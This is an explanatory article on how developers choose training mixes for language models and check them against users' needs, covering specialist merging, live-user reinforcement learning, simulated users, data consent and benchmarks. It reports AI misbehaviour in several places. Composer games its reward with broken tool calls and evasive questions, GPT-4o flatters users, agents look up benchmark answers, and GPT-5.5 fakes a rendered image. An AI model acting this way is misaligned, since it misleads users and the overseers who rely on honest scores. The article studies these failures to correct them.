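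Distillation from Solar Open 2's twelve specialists requires a lot of memory. Each specialist has 250 billion weights, and all twelve don't fit in the processors' memory together, so the developers keep one there and swap in the others as needed. Choosing a teacher for each training example can also be difficult. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing the teacher according to the dataset the example came from. This works for a mathematics problem, but a request to analyse sales figures and then write to a customer could need two teachers.

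The K2-Horizon team trained its specialists with widely different settings. Its largest model had five specialists, for search, office-style knowledge work, tool use, reasoning and instruction following. In each training step, the tool-use specialist made 128 attempts at each of 16 tasks, while the instruction-following specialist made eight attempts at each of 128 tasks. The highest learning rate among the specialists was five times the lowest.

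The team then merged the specialists' weights directly, which took a few minutes. If only one of the five had changed a weight, the merged model kept that change in full, whereas a plain average would have shrunk it to a fifth. If several had changed it, the team averaged their changes. All the specialists had changed the parts of the network that process every token, so the team used a more elaborate method for those parts.

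| Test | Before | Relevant specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 37.8 | No specialist | 46.1 |

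The merged model lost about a third of the gain on banking but beat the specialists on search and instruction following. It also improved at command-line work, for which there was no specialist. These results suggest that some skills from one specialist helped with another's tasks. The team didn't train a single model on all the tasks for comparison, so we can't tell whether separate training was better than mixing the tasks.

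### What published mixes reveal

Even in K2-Horizon's unusually open recipe, the task counts are a poor guide to how the team divided training. The developers used 5,600 knowledge-work tasks, 7,500 reasoning problems and 15,000 instruction-following prompts, but the number of attempts depends on how long each specialist trained. At 2,048 attempts per step, the tool-use specialist's 100 steps come to about 205,000 attempts and the search specialist's 40 steps to about 82,000. The developers then merged all five specialists with equal weight, regardless of how many attempts each had made.

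In a smaller experiment reported in *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), students learned from specialists on 2,700 prompts, with 900 each for mathematics, code and instruction following. An equal split is a neutral choice for comparing methods, but a product's users are unlikely to divide their requests that way. A developer who trains specialists therefore still has to decide how to divide training later, when choosing the student's mix or the weights for the merge.

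### Composer 2, a model for one application

Cursor's task is narrower because Composer 2 only has to work inside the company's own coding product. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the training mix reflects the most common ways people use that product. Besides changing code, they use it to answer questions, make plans, sort out version-control problems and watch long-running jobs. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says the aim is to cover the full range of what developers ask for.

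The Cursor team changed the mix during training, drawing harder tasks more often in the later stages. It judged difficulty by how many turns the attempts took and how much reasoning they contained. The team never trained on the same prompt twice, which requires a large supply of tasks. It also scored behavior that tests of the code miss, for example by rewarding good communication and penalizing unfinished items on a to-do list.

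Even within a single application, users want several kinds of help, and what they want changes. Cursor's developers have increasingly asked agents to run long commands, monitor experiments and analyse data, and the team updates its internal benchmark to match.

### Specialised models or one general model

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital in an interview that a model is like a storage drive because its weights can hold only a limited amount of information. A company that cares only about software engineering should therefore use all of that capacity for it. The company can then use a smaller model, which is cheaper to run. Cassano said Composer cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's Opus. Training can also teach a model how a product's tools behave, which is hard to explain in a prompt.

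Composer's results make this plausible. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark. Of two leading general models of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.8% at its highest reasoning setting and 61.6% at its default, while GPT-5.5 scored 64.3% and 59.2%. The benchmark comes from Cursor's engineers and closely resembles the work Composer trained for, so it favours Composer.

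The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that earlier coding models had lost to larger models trained on all kinds of text. Cassano replied that the large laboratories also train heavily on code, so their general models are partly specialised too. But Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, a general model with about a trillion weights, so its success supports specialising a strong general model much more strongly than it supports building a narrow one from the start.

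One argument for a general model is that a single task can require several skills. A user may ask an assistant to find an error in a spreadsheet, write a program to prevent it and explain the problem to a client. With separate models, a system has to choose a model for each part and pass the relevant facts between them. A general model can also use skills from one area in another, as the merged K2-Horizon model seems to have done. And it can attempt requests that nobody planned for, which matters when people's needs change faster than a company can build specialized models.

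The two sides disagree about whether practice on other work uses up capacity that a model needs. Yang and colleagues' small model shows little sign of this. Mixed training beat single-subject training by 1.7 points on science and 7.3 on logic, but lost by 2.3 on mathematics. However, the mixed model had trained on three times as many problems in total, and three sets of short questions may use far less than the full capacity of even a small model. A better test would give two copies of one model the same amount of coding practice, add other work to one of them, and compare their coding.

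A company with one product, many users and its own usage data has good reason to train a specialist model, especially if the cost of each request matters. The developer of a general assistant can't control what users ask for next, so specialist models are more useful to it as a stage in training than as finished products.

### Protecting rare but important uses

In batches of 128 tasks drawn in proportion to use, a type of request that makes up 0.1% of use appears about once every eight batches. If a mistake on it could injure someone, a developer can set a minimum share for it. A minimum of 2% would put two or three of these tasks in every batch and reduce the training on everything else by less than 2%.

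The right minimum depends on results, since some skills need more practice than others. The developer can therefore set a required success rate $m_k$ for each important use and look for the mix that satisfies

$$\text{maximise } J_q(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_\pi(k)\ge m_k.$$

If the model falls below the required rate on questions about drug doses, the developer trains it more on them, even if the average across users drops slightly. A large gain in coding can't offset the shortfall, though it could if the developer had only given dose questions a higher value.

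A specialist can also protect a use that would be neglected in a large mix. Solar Open 2 has one for safety and another for declining to answer when the model lacks the knowledge. Half of K2-Horizon's instruction-following prompts were factual questions, and the model should decline to answer half of those. For that half, the reward was 1 for declining and 0 for any answer. For the other factual questions, it was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for declining, so guessing had a higher expected reward than declining only if the model was more than 25% likely to be right. After merging, the model's score for avoiding made-up answers rose from 15.1 to 34.9 on a test of factual knowledge, while its accuracy barely changed.

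The combining stage can also erode skills that none of the new teachers covers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes how NVIDIA dealt with this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher for those areas. For example, if a model could already explain legal letters well and had no legal specialist, it would be trained on legal tasks to stay close to its earlier version's answers. This can preserve a skill but not improve it, so a rare use that the model has never handled well still needs tasks of its own.

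## Learning from real and simulated users

Users of a popular product bring new requests every day, so the company that makes it has tasks that match what they ask for. Training on live use turns each request into a task, with the user's files and tools as the environment and the user's reaction as the reward. The company doesn't have to build copies of users' computers or guess how people word their requests.

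Copies can also distort what a model learns. Federico Cassano of Cursor said in Sequoia Capital's interview that a model can sometimes tell it is in a fake environment and will then try tricks to get a better reward. The user is even harder to copy than the computer.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. Cursor releases a version to users, records how they respond in the editor, turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, and uses the rewards to update the model's weights. Before release, the new version has to pass a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse at anything. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day, and nearly all the data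 comes from the version it is updating.

The rewards are noisy because a programmer may delete a good edit when the plan changes, or keep a bad one without reading it. Each request also usually gets only one attempt, so training can't compare eight attempts at the same task, as GRPO does. Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches to see progress. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simpler loop, in which the reward depends on whether the user accepts or rejects the model's response. This loop updates the model with PPO, which doesn't need several attempts at each task.

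Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5, a predecessor of Composer 2, by giving different versions to different users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%.

All three changes are in the right direction, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting levels, and are reporting on their own company's product. Changes this small take large samples to detect. If 5% of replies led to a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring the share to about 4.84%, and detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 300,000 replies from each version. Cursor may well have had that many. But people may have complained less because the model was faster, not because its code was better. The comparison also can't show whether the same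 amount of extra training in simulated environments would have worked as well.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer learned two ways to avoid low rewards. The first was to make an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call.

A model can learn to make broken calls even when those examples are discarded and have no direct effect on its weights. On a hard task, most valid attempts fail, and training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions have to add up to 1, so the probability of a broken call can rise without earning a reward. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

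The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. If an edit scored +1 when the user kept it and −1 when the user rejected it, an edit with a 30% chance of being kept would average −0.4, while a clarifying question would score 0. Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits. Asking is the right response to an ambiguous request, but nothing in the reward function limited it, and the share of replies that contained edits would have kept falling sharply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, but hasn't published the new formula.

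This kind of avoidance can make a product's statistics look better. Suppose users keep 90% of 80 easy edits and 40% of 20 hard ones, which is 80% overall. If the model asks questions instead of attempting any of the hard edits, the share that users keep rises to 90%, but they get eight fewer useful edits. A company that tracks the share of edits users keep therefore also needs to track how many the model attempts.

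Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is riskier in live training but harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and will notice. They treat each attempt to cheat as evidence of a flaw in the reward. Relying on users works for failures they can see and dislike, but they may not complain about a model that gets a better reaction by telling them what they want to hear.

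### When users approve of bad advice

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, was changing the model's instructions by Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

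OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

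A small example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. The main grader scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users on average rate the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on the main grader | Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
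| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Both graders give the same scores as before, but training now favours the flattering answer. In this example, the preference switches when the ratings' weight exceeds 43%.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, so we can't tell from this episode what effect the ratings had by themselves.

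Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because it trusted the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that had helped to train the model, so it was poorly suited to showing that those ratings were misleading. Cursor's comparison may have a similar weakness, because edits influenced both the reward and one of the reported results.

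OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That is sensible, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than short-term feedback.

### Late, missing and repeated feedback

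Most of Composer's users respond within an hour of an edit, but a bug may not appear for a week. By then, a company that releases a version every five hours could have released 33 more, so waiting for better evidence means training on attempts by older versions of the model. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. However, a security flaw in a finished result can still go unnoticed for months.

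Many users give no explicit feedback, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers please the user and 100 don't. If 2% of pleased users and 10% of disappointed ones leave a rating, the company receives 18 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, an approval rate of 64%. If a warmer tone then makes pleased users twice as likely to leave a rating, approval rises to 78%, even though the number of answers that please the user is still 900.

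Developers can look for weaker evidence of satisfaction in what users do next. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a reward based on the user's next message. The reward is higher if the user carries on without correcting the answer, and lower if they show dissatisfaction or repeat a preference. The system uses this reward to update its record of the user's preferences, not the language model's weights. The reward can cover people who never click a rating button, but it misses those who give up and close the window, because they send no next message.

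Purchases are easier to verify. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes live feedback as "heterogeneous, sparse, and noisy". Its method, LOFA, trains the agent by reinforcement learning on whether the customer bought something. It also finds instructions in the conversation, such as a request for cheaper shoes without leather, and turns them into feedback on each token the agent wrote, which helps with credit assignment. The paper reports better recommendations and more helpful replies than with other methods. A sale is still an imperfect measure of benefit, because the customer may return or regret the purchase.

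Frequent users of a product supply more of the feedback. If ten people send 50 messages each and 90 people send two each, the ten frequent users write 74% of the messages. A model trained on every message equally would learn mostly from a tenth of its users. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), about a shopping app that suggests questions to customers, reports engagement both per person and per interaction. A large gap between the two would show that a few people account for much of the change. A developer can weight the feedback by person instead of by message, as in usage studies.

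Live use, like a training mix copied from a usage log, favours tasks that the model already handles. Practising hard tasks on real users also wastes their time. With a 2% pass rate, about 49 people get a failed attempt for every one whose request succeeds. A developer can run those attempts in a simulated environment instead.

### How simulated users differ from people

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person who wants something. It can repeat a request hundreds of times and ask for things that real users have given up on. Developers use simulated users to train and test agents, often without checking whether the simulated users behave like people.

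Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made this check for customer service in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a test for agents that normally uses a simulated customer. Three different people did each task. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

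They measured each habit, such as how often a customer is polite, and compared the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\text{similarity}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

The similarity score is 100 when the rates match. GPT-4o's messages were polite 49.0% of the time and people's 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

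Zhou and colleagues grouped the habits into four scores. They added a score for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent matched people's, and another for how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matched its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six. The table compares the scores of the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, with the agreement between separate groups of people.

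| Component | Between people | Best simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How they give information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The simulated customers were generally easier to serve than real people. Simulators often gave a full name, an email address and an order number in their first message, whereas a person might say only that they needed help with a return. Simulators also used less accusatory language when the conversation went badly. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues didn't train any agents, but an agent trained with such simulators would get little practice at drawing out missing details or calming someone down.

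Simulators were also unreliable as graders. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more human-like than people did, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. The benchmark's automatic database check also differed from participants' judgments. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

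Later audits found faults in τ-bench, which may explain some of that disagreement. People's judgements are also imperfect, since a customer can be happy with a refund that the shop's policy forbids. The participants were acting, and someone whose own flight has been cancelled may be less patient. Most participants also came from one English-speaking American population.

Fixing one habit can make others worse. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, some habits moved closer to the human rates, but the model's overall index on a sample of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

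Mehri and colleagues found a gap between real and simulated users in coding and writing as well. They took 5,000 real conversations of each kind from the public collection WildChat, extracted what each user wanted, and gave that goal to 24 simulators. They measured how much real and simulated behaviour differed with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 means no difference. Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the closest simulators, differed from real users by 0.246 in coding and 0.466 in writing. In coding, it rarely reproduced people's terse, commanding messages, and it added greetings and thanks that few of them would write. The larger gap in writing is unfortunate because writing is also harder to grade automatically.

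A simulator that does well in one setting can do badly in another. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, almost matched Gemini in Mehri and colleagues' coding conversations but scored only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index. Zhou and colleagues think the specialised simulators had trouble following the detailed instructions for playing a customer. Developers therefore need to test a simulator on the kind of work they will use it for.

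Mixing simulators can bring them closer to real users. When Mehri and colleagues chose between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at random for each conversation, the coding gap fell to 0.226. Pairing two simulators with similar habits didn't help, and even the best mixture remained far from real users. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area. A developer could also use simulators to give the model practice with rare or difficult requests, and use feedback from real users to correct habits that suit only simulated ones.

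### Consent and privacy

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026). These defaults cover training in general, so they don't show which conversations a company uses for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says that data sharing is on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans. People can switch it off for new conversations, and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* adds that temporary chats are never used for training. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April GitHub would also train on individual users' prompts to its coding assistant, Copilot, along with Copilot's suggestions and related code, unless they opted out. GitHub doesn't train on stored private projects,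 but it may use code from them that someone gives Copilot while working.

In 2025, Anthropic switched from asking users to opt in to training on their data to letting them opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). If users allow training, Anthropic keeps the data for five years (Anthropic, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*). Google's Gemini has a setting called Keep Activity. When it is on, Google can train on users' chats, according to the privacy notice as quoted by the monitoring service ConductAtlas. Turning it off prevents training on future chats, but Google says human reviewers may still help protect users and the public.

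Anthropic and Google may both train on material that people send as feedback, even if those people have otherwise opted out. Someone who clicks a feedback button to complain about a wrong answer may not realise that this also allows training. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* makes another exception for conversations flagged for safety review, which the company may use to improve its detection of harmful use.

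Companies try to remove personal details before training. Anthropic separates conversations from account identifiers and filters or obscures sensitive data. But the content of a conversation can still identify someone, and that person may not be the user. When a manager pastes in an employee's sick note, only the manager has had the chance to accept or refuse the terms. Anthropic encourages people not to process personal data with its products, but a good deal of ordinary office work involves such data.

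Businesses get stronger protection against training on their data. OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products or API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic says it trains on data from its commercial products only if customers join a partner programme, submit feedback or otherwise opt in. Google doesn't use Workspace customers' content to train models outside their organisation without permission, and GitHub exempts Copilot's Business and Enterprise plans from training.

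Cursor applies the same idea through a setting called Privacy Mode. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that the company doesn't train on customers' data when the setting is on but may use their code, prompts and editing actions when it is off. Cursor turns it on by default for teams, so in live training Composer probably learns more from individual programmers than from companies, whose code and ways of working can be quite different. A developer who wants a model to serve businesses has to get some business tasks from volunteers, paid experts or simulation instead.

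## Checking whether training has covered what users want

A high score on the training tasks shows that the model has learned those tasks. To find out whether they covered what users want, a developer has to test the model on user requests that were kept out of training.

### Testing on recent requests

The developer starts with a sample of recent requests, perhaps from the past month. It is safer to keep everything from certain users and projects out of training, because people often reword a request or ask many questions about the same project, so leaving out only the sampled requests isn't enough. Each sampled request needs an environment and a grader, as a training task does. If the test uses the same grader as training, it will also reward the model for exploiting any loopholes it has learned.

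Each kind of request also needs enough tasks for a score of its own. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, a kind that makes up 5% of use will supply only about 50. If the model's true success rate on it is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 7 points. With five kinds of request, testing 200 of each would halve that error. The developer then weights the scores by demand:

$$\hat J_q=\sum_k \hat q(k)\,\hat s(k),$$

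where $\hat q(k)$ is the estimated share of requests of kind $k$ and $\hat s(k)$ is the measured success rate. The next table compares two versions of an invented model.

| Kind of request | Share of use | Old version | New version | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 35% | 75% | 77% | +0.7 |
| Coding | 30% | 60% | 72% | +3.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 25% | 50% | 56% | +1.5 |
| Tax and benefit forms | 10% | 64% | 49% | −1.5 |
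| All requests | 100% | 63.2% | 67.5% | +4.3 |

The average rises by more than four points, but the model now fails more than half of the tasks that involve help with forms. With 200 tasks of each kind, chance alone typically shifts the measured change for each kind by four or five points. The drop on forms is therefore probably real, but the gain in writing may be due to chance.

A gain in one row can also include a decline for some requests. If 10% of the writing requests are in Spanish, a 4-point gain in the other languages and a 16-point loss in Spanish would produce the 2-point rise. Only about 20 of the 200 writing tasks would be in Spanish, too few to measure the loss reliably, so a developer who cares about Spanish speakers needs a separate sample of their requests.

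The test needs new requests as demand changes. If a tenth of all requests shifts from writing to spreadsheets, the new version's average falls by 2.1 points although the model hasn't changed. Calculating the average once with the old shares of requests and once with the new shares separates a change in the model from a change in what people ask for. The old tasks are still useful for comparing versions, but developers who keep choosing the version that does best on them will gradually fit the model to those tasks.

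### Public benchmarks and the labour market

Outsiders can't run this test because they have no usage logs, and even the developer's logs leave out work that people never bring to the model. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford instead compared public tests of agents with the whole American labour market.

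The researchers collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks, and used O\*NET, the American occupational database, to describe work in 1,016 occupations across 23 job families, which the study calls domains. A second list contains 41 skills, such as getting information and working with computers. To save money, the researchers analysed a sample of 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 matched each task to every relevant domain and skill. In a check of 90 tasks, agreement between the model and two people was about 90%.

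Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domains and 85.4% of the skills. Coverage was higher for skills because many jobs share them. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for only 7.6% of American employment. Other fields had few tasks, even though much of their work is done on computers.

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
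|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks also covered skills unevenly. Getting information and working with computers dominated, although they account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is split among skills according to their importance to that job. Few tasks involved dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues say the imbalance is mainly because benchmark builders prefer work that is easy to describe and check.

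The 56.5% figure overstates coverage. It means that 13 of the 23 job families are covered, but a family counts as covered if it has just one matching task. A task about approving an invoice could count for management, although managers also hire people, settle disputes and decide which projects to stop.

A stricter measure would count a kind of work only if the test contains at least $m$ tasks of that kind, $n_k\ge m$, and would weight it by demand:

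$$\sum_k q(k)\,\mathbf{1}[n_k\ge m].$$

Suppose a test has 91 coding tasks and one task from each of nine other kinds of work. If coding makes up 20% of demand, and the developer counts a kind of work as covered only if the test has at least ten tasks of that kind, the test covers 20% of demand even though it includes all ten kinds.

Many tasks of the right kind may still be too simple. In the study, 27% of benchmark tasks needed only one skill. Agents' success rates fell sharply as software tasks became more complex, so a developer should report results by complexity as well as by subject.

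The study is only indirect evidence about what models practise. Laboratories buy and build private training tasks, and a laboratory could have thousands of management tasks unlike those in any public benchmark. But benchmarks influence what developers try to improve, and work that is hard to grade in a public test is also hard to grade in training. The low share for management is therefore a good reason to test a model on management work, but it doesn't prove that the model had no practice. Employment also doesn't measure user demand.

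### CursorBench, a test built from real sessions

A company with its own product can test this much more directly. Cursor builds CursorBench from its engineers' working sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows that these tasks have much shorter instructions than public tests (a median of 390 characters) but need much larger code changes (a median of 181 lines). Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one task that contains only an error trace and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model will question them.

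The choice of test affects how much a model seems to have improved. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the model it started from. On the public SWE-bench Multilingual, run with Cursor's own software, the rise was smaller, from 65.1% to 73.7%. The public test may not measure some improvements that Cursor's users would notice. But Composer was trained for the kind of work those users do, so the larger gain may not carry over to other companies' programmers.

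Newer versions of the test cover more kinds of work. Version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and bug fixing. Cursor added planning, code review and questions about existing code in version 3.1, then instruction following and advanced tool use in 3.2. Version 4.0 added long tasks, including investigations and managing running jobs. The table shows Cursor's published scores for five models, with Gemini at its high effort setting and the Claude models at their maximum.

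| Model | Version 3.1 | Version 3.2 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not listed | Not listed | 57.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | Not listed | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not listed | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.2% | 61.5% | 34.1% |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 56.1% | 27.7% |

Composer 2.5 was 2 points ahead of Sonnet 5 on version 3.1 of the test, but 5.4 points behind on version 3.2 and 6.4 behind on version 4.0. Composer's training may have matched the earlier kinds of request better than the later ones. Alternatively, Sonnet may have been able to do more work on long problems, since its maximum setting costs about ten times as much per task on version 4.0. A developer who had stopped updating the test at version 3.1 would have missed both the drop and the change in order.

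Slinko and colleagues recommend stating which use each benchmark represents. CursorBench represents the work of one company's engineers, who may write shorter instructions and work on larger programs than most of the company's customers do.

Keeping the tasks private didn't fully protect them either. Cursor disclosed that the training data for Grok 4.5 had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code. Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% on version 3.2, and Cursor doesn't know how much the copy helped.

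### When training tasks imitate public tests

A lab can raise its score on a public benchmark without copying any test questions by building similar training tasks. This may make models more useful, but the score will usually rise faster than the usefulness. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of SWE-Bench Pro but only 44.8% of the messages in the JetBrains study. If training raised success on both kinds of request by 20 points and changed nothing else, the benchmark score would rise by 18.8 points and the average for those users by 9.0. The users' gain would be smaller if the training tasks also copied the benchmark's long, precise instructions. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare training on benchmark-like tasks to teaching a school student to the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

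Contamination, which means that test questions or answers have entered the training data, can widen the gap. If the model remembers the answers to a share $c$ of the tasks and solves a share $s$ of the others, its score is

$$c+(1-c)\,s.$$

A model that would otherwise solve half the tasks in a benchmark scores 60% if it remembers the answers to a fifth of them. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce some of its reference solutions from memory.

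Agents can also look up answers during a test. An automatically generated news brief, DoNews' *Cursor研究发现编程AI在基准测试中频繁“作弊”* (2026), summarises a Cursor study of SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved an existing fix for 63% of the problems it solved, mostly from the web. Blocking access to the web and the project's history lowered its score from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of this drop may be unfair to the models, because programmers also read documentation on the web.

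One way to protect a test is to use work whose solutions were never public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from private companies. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 38.8%, but the test has only ten tasks, so it can't represent software work in general. Another way is to keep the test public and replace tasks that are no longer useful. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed two tasks because their solutions had become public and two because all the latest models solved them every time. A developer can estimate the combined effect of contamination and imitation by comparing a model's score on a public test with its score on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty.

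### Tests of paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare a model's work with a professional's, but their headline results are very different.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Professionals in 44 occupations | Freelancers on the website Upwork |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, 10 of them public |
| Success | Experts judge the model's work as good as or better than a professional's | Evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept the work as at least equal to the freelancer's |
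| Best result at release | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best later result | About 74% | 15.8% |

The two later results came from different models, which may explain part of the gap. The type of work probably matters more. Remote Labor Index projects include animation, architecture, audio and 3D models, and a person takes a median of 11.5 hours to complete one, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Length alone doesn't explain the low scores, because the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

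The 15.8% is Claude Fable 5's result, followed by Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Newer models may do better. Part of the rise since release may come from the testing conditions, because the later models had larger budgets and a second agent that criticised their work before submission.

People grade every project, which is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge adjusted to match human decisions about older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did, so it is more useful for comparing versions than for estimating how much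 work a model can do.

A new model can improve on its predecessor at some kinds of work and get worse at another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it also beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at business workflows, by 69% to 60%. But it scored about 45 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis's independent adaptation of GDPval. On the usual Elo scale, the older model's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have stopped too early on work that needed more checking.

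Neither test covers everything people ask of a general assistant. GDPval leaves out personal requests and most occupations. The Remote Labor Index includes 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service. A developer would have to weight the results for each kind of work by how much demand there is for it among the developer's own users, and add tests for whatever is missing.

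An organisation can also test models on its own work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the grading criteria. A report with one serious error can meet most of its criteria and still be unusable, so this score doesn't mean the models could replace staff on 65% of the tasks. Epoch concluded that the models could not yet do its staff's jobs.

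### Signs of poor coverage

When test results are disappointing, the pattern of failures often suggests what is missing from training.

| Sign | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Public scores rise, but scores on users' requests don't | Training tasks imitate the public tests, or answers have leaked | Test new tasks of the same kind as the public ones |
| Training reward rises, but new tasks of the same kind don't improve | Too few different tasks, or a loophole in the grader | Read the highest-scoring attempts |
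| One kind of request gets worse while the average rises | Its share of training is too small, or other practice is harming it | Restore its share in a short training run |
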